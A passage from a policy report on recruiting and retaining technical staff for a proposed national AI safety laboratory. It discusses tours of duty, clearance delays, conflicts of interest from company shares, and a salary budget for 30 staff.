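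Company researchers change jobs often, and not always for money. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, the AI company she co-founded, because the role was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused job. Within days, The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI. A laboratory that needed months to grant a security clearance would have missed her. To hire researchers like her, it would need to know them already and have an unclassified post ready.

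The most attractive offer would be a specific project lasting one or two years, such as building a test for nuclear or chemical risks that the whole industry could use. The researcher could then return to a company with knowledge few others have. The evidence that many would accept is weak, since the nearest example is an unknown number of staff at the UK institute who gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages.

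For senior research leaders, the main attraction would be the chance to shape a new programme, which Leung and Irving had at the UK institute. Panel members quoted by the Federation of American Scientists thought the best sponsors of FFRDCs decide only what they want to learn and let the laboratory decide how to learn it. A leader should ask for that freedom in writing, because the Energy Department's closer oversight of its laboratories has led to complaints of micromanagement.

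Pay matters here too, and matching METR's salaries would be easier to justify for two or three people than for a whole team. Judging by the British examples, these leaders might stay for two or three years. But there are very few examples, all British, and those recruits had a prime minister's backing. Senior academics are a more realistic target because they give up less money, and some could keep a university post while working at the laboratory.

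### People already rich from shares

Someone who has made tens of millions of dollars from Anthropic's listing might want influence, interesting problems and freedom from a manager, and could find a laboratory job more bearable than a federal one. Federal divestment rules do not automatically apply to a laboratory's contractor staff.

The shares would still create a conflict of interest. An FFRDC must work in the public interest and be free of such conflicts, and few people would trust a test of Anthropic's models by someone with a fortune in Anthropic shares. The laboratory would have to keep that researcher away from Anthropic's models or ask them to sell the shares. A researcher who sold would probably not get the tax deferral that federal employees get when they sell for this reason. Someone who had already moved the money into index funds would have much less of a conflict.

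Wealthy recruits can stay or leave depending on whether they still like the work. The listing is only weeks old, so there is almost no evidence on what they will choose. A laboratory should welcome them without basing its plans on them.

### Permanent posts and tours of duty

Classified testing should go to permanent staff, or at least to people on long terms, because a year's wait for clearance uses up half of a two-year tour of duty but only a sixth of a six-year term. The same staff should be responsible for the software that runs the tests, because every later result depends on somebody understanding it. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the machine learning research scientist post is permanent, while the software developer and research engineer posts are "flexible terms" with a limit of six years. An AI safety programme might instead make some of its engineers permanent.

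Tours of duty suit company staff because the current knowledge they would bring goes out of date anyway, and because they have the strongest reasons to go back. A famous research leader could also come on a tour if a permanent deputy knew the work equally well. The deputy would be needed because part of the team might follow when the leader left, as happened when Irving left the UK institute.

New PhDs and most young engineers fit between the two, on long appointments that can become permanent. One job site lists Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Machine Learning* postdoctoral post as "temporary to permanent", so such appointments would need no new rule. The table shows what a programme of 30 technical staff might look like. The lengths of stay are guesses, and the first is optimistic given Sandia's experience.

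| Posts | Number | Average stay | New hires a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent: classified testing, test software, deputy leaders | 12 | 7 years | 1.7 |
| Terms of up to six years: new PhDs and young engineers | 12 | 4 years | 3.0 |
| Tours of duty: company staff and senior leaders | 6 | 2 years | 3.0 |

The programme would have to hire about eight people a year, or 15 a year if all 30 came for two-year tours. Perhaps half of those 15 would still be waiting for clearance at any given time.

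Suppose four of the 30 earned $500,000, fourteen earned Livermore's $222,564 and the other twelve earned $138,480. With a third added for benefits, they would cost about $9 million a year. Paying the four at METR's level instead of Livermore's accounts for only $1.5 million of that. The budget for the smaller version of the National AI Laboratory would cover the full $9 million, with money left for computing. A programme with a limited budget should spend it on those four people first, because the new PhDs who are easiest to attract will want to know who will teach them.
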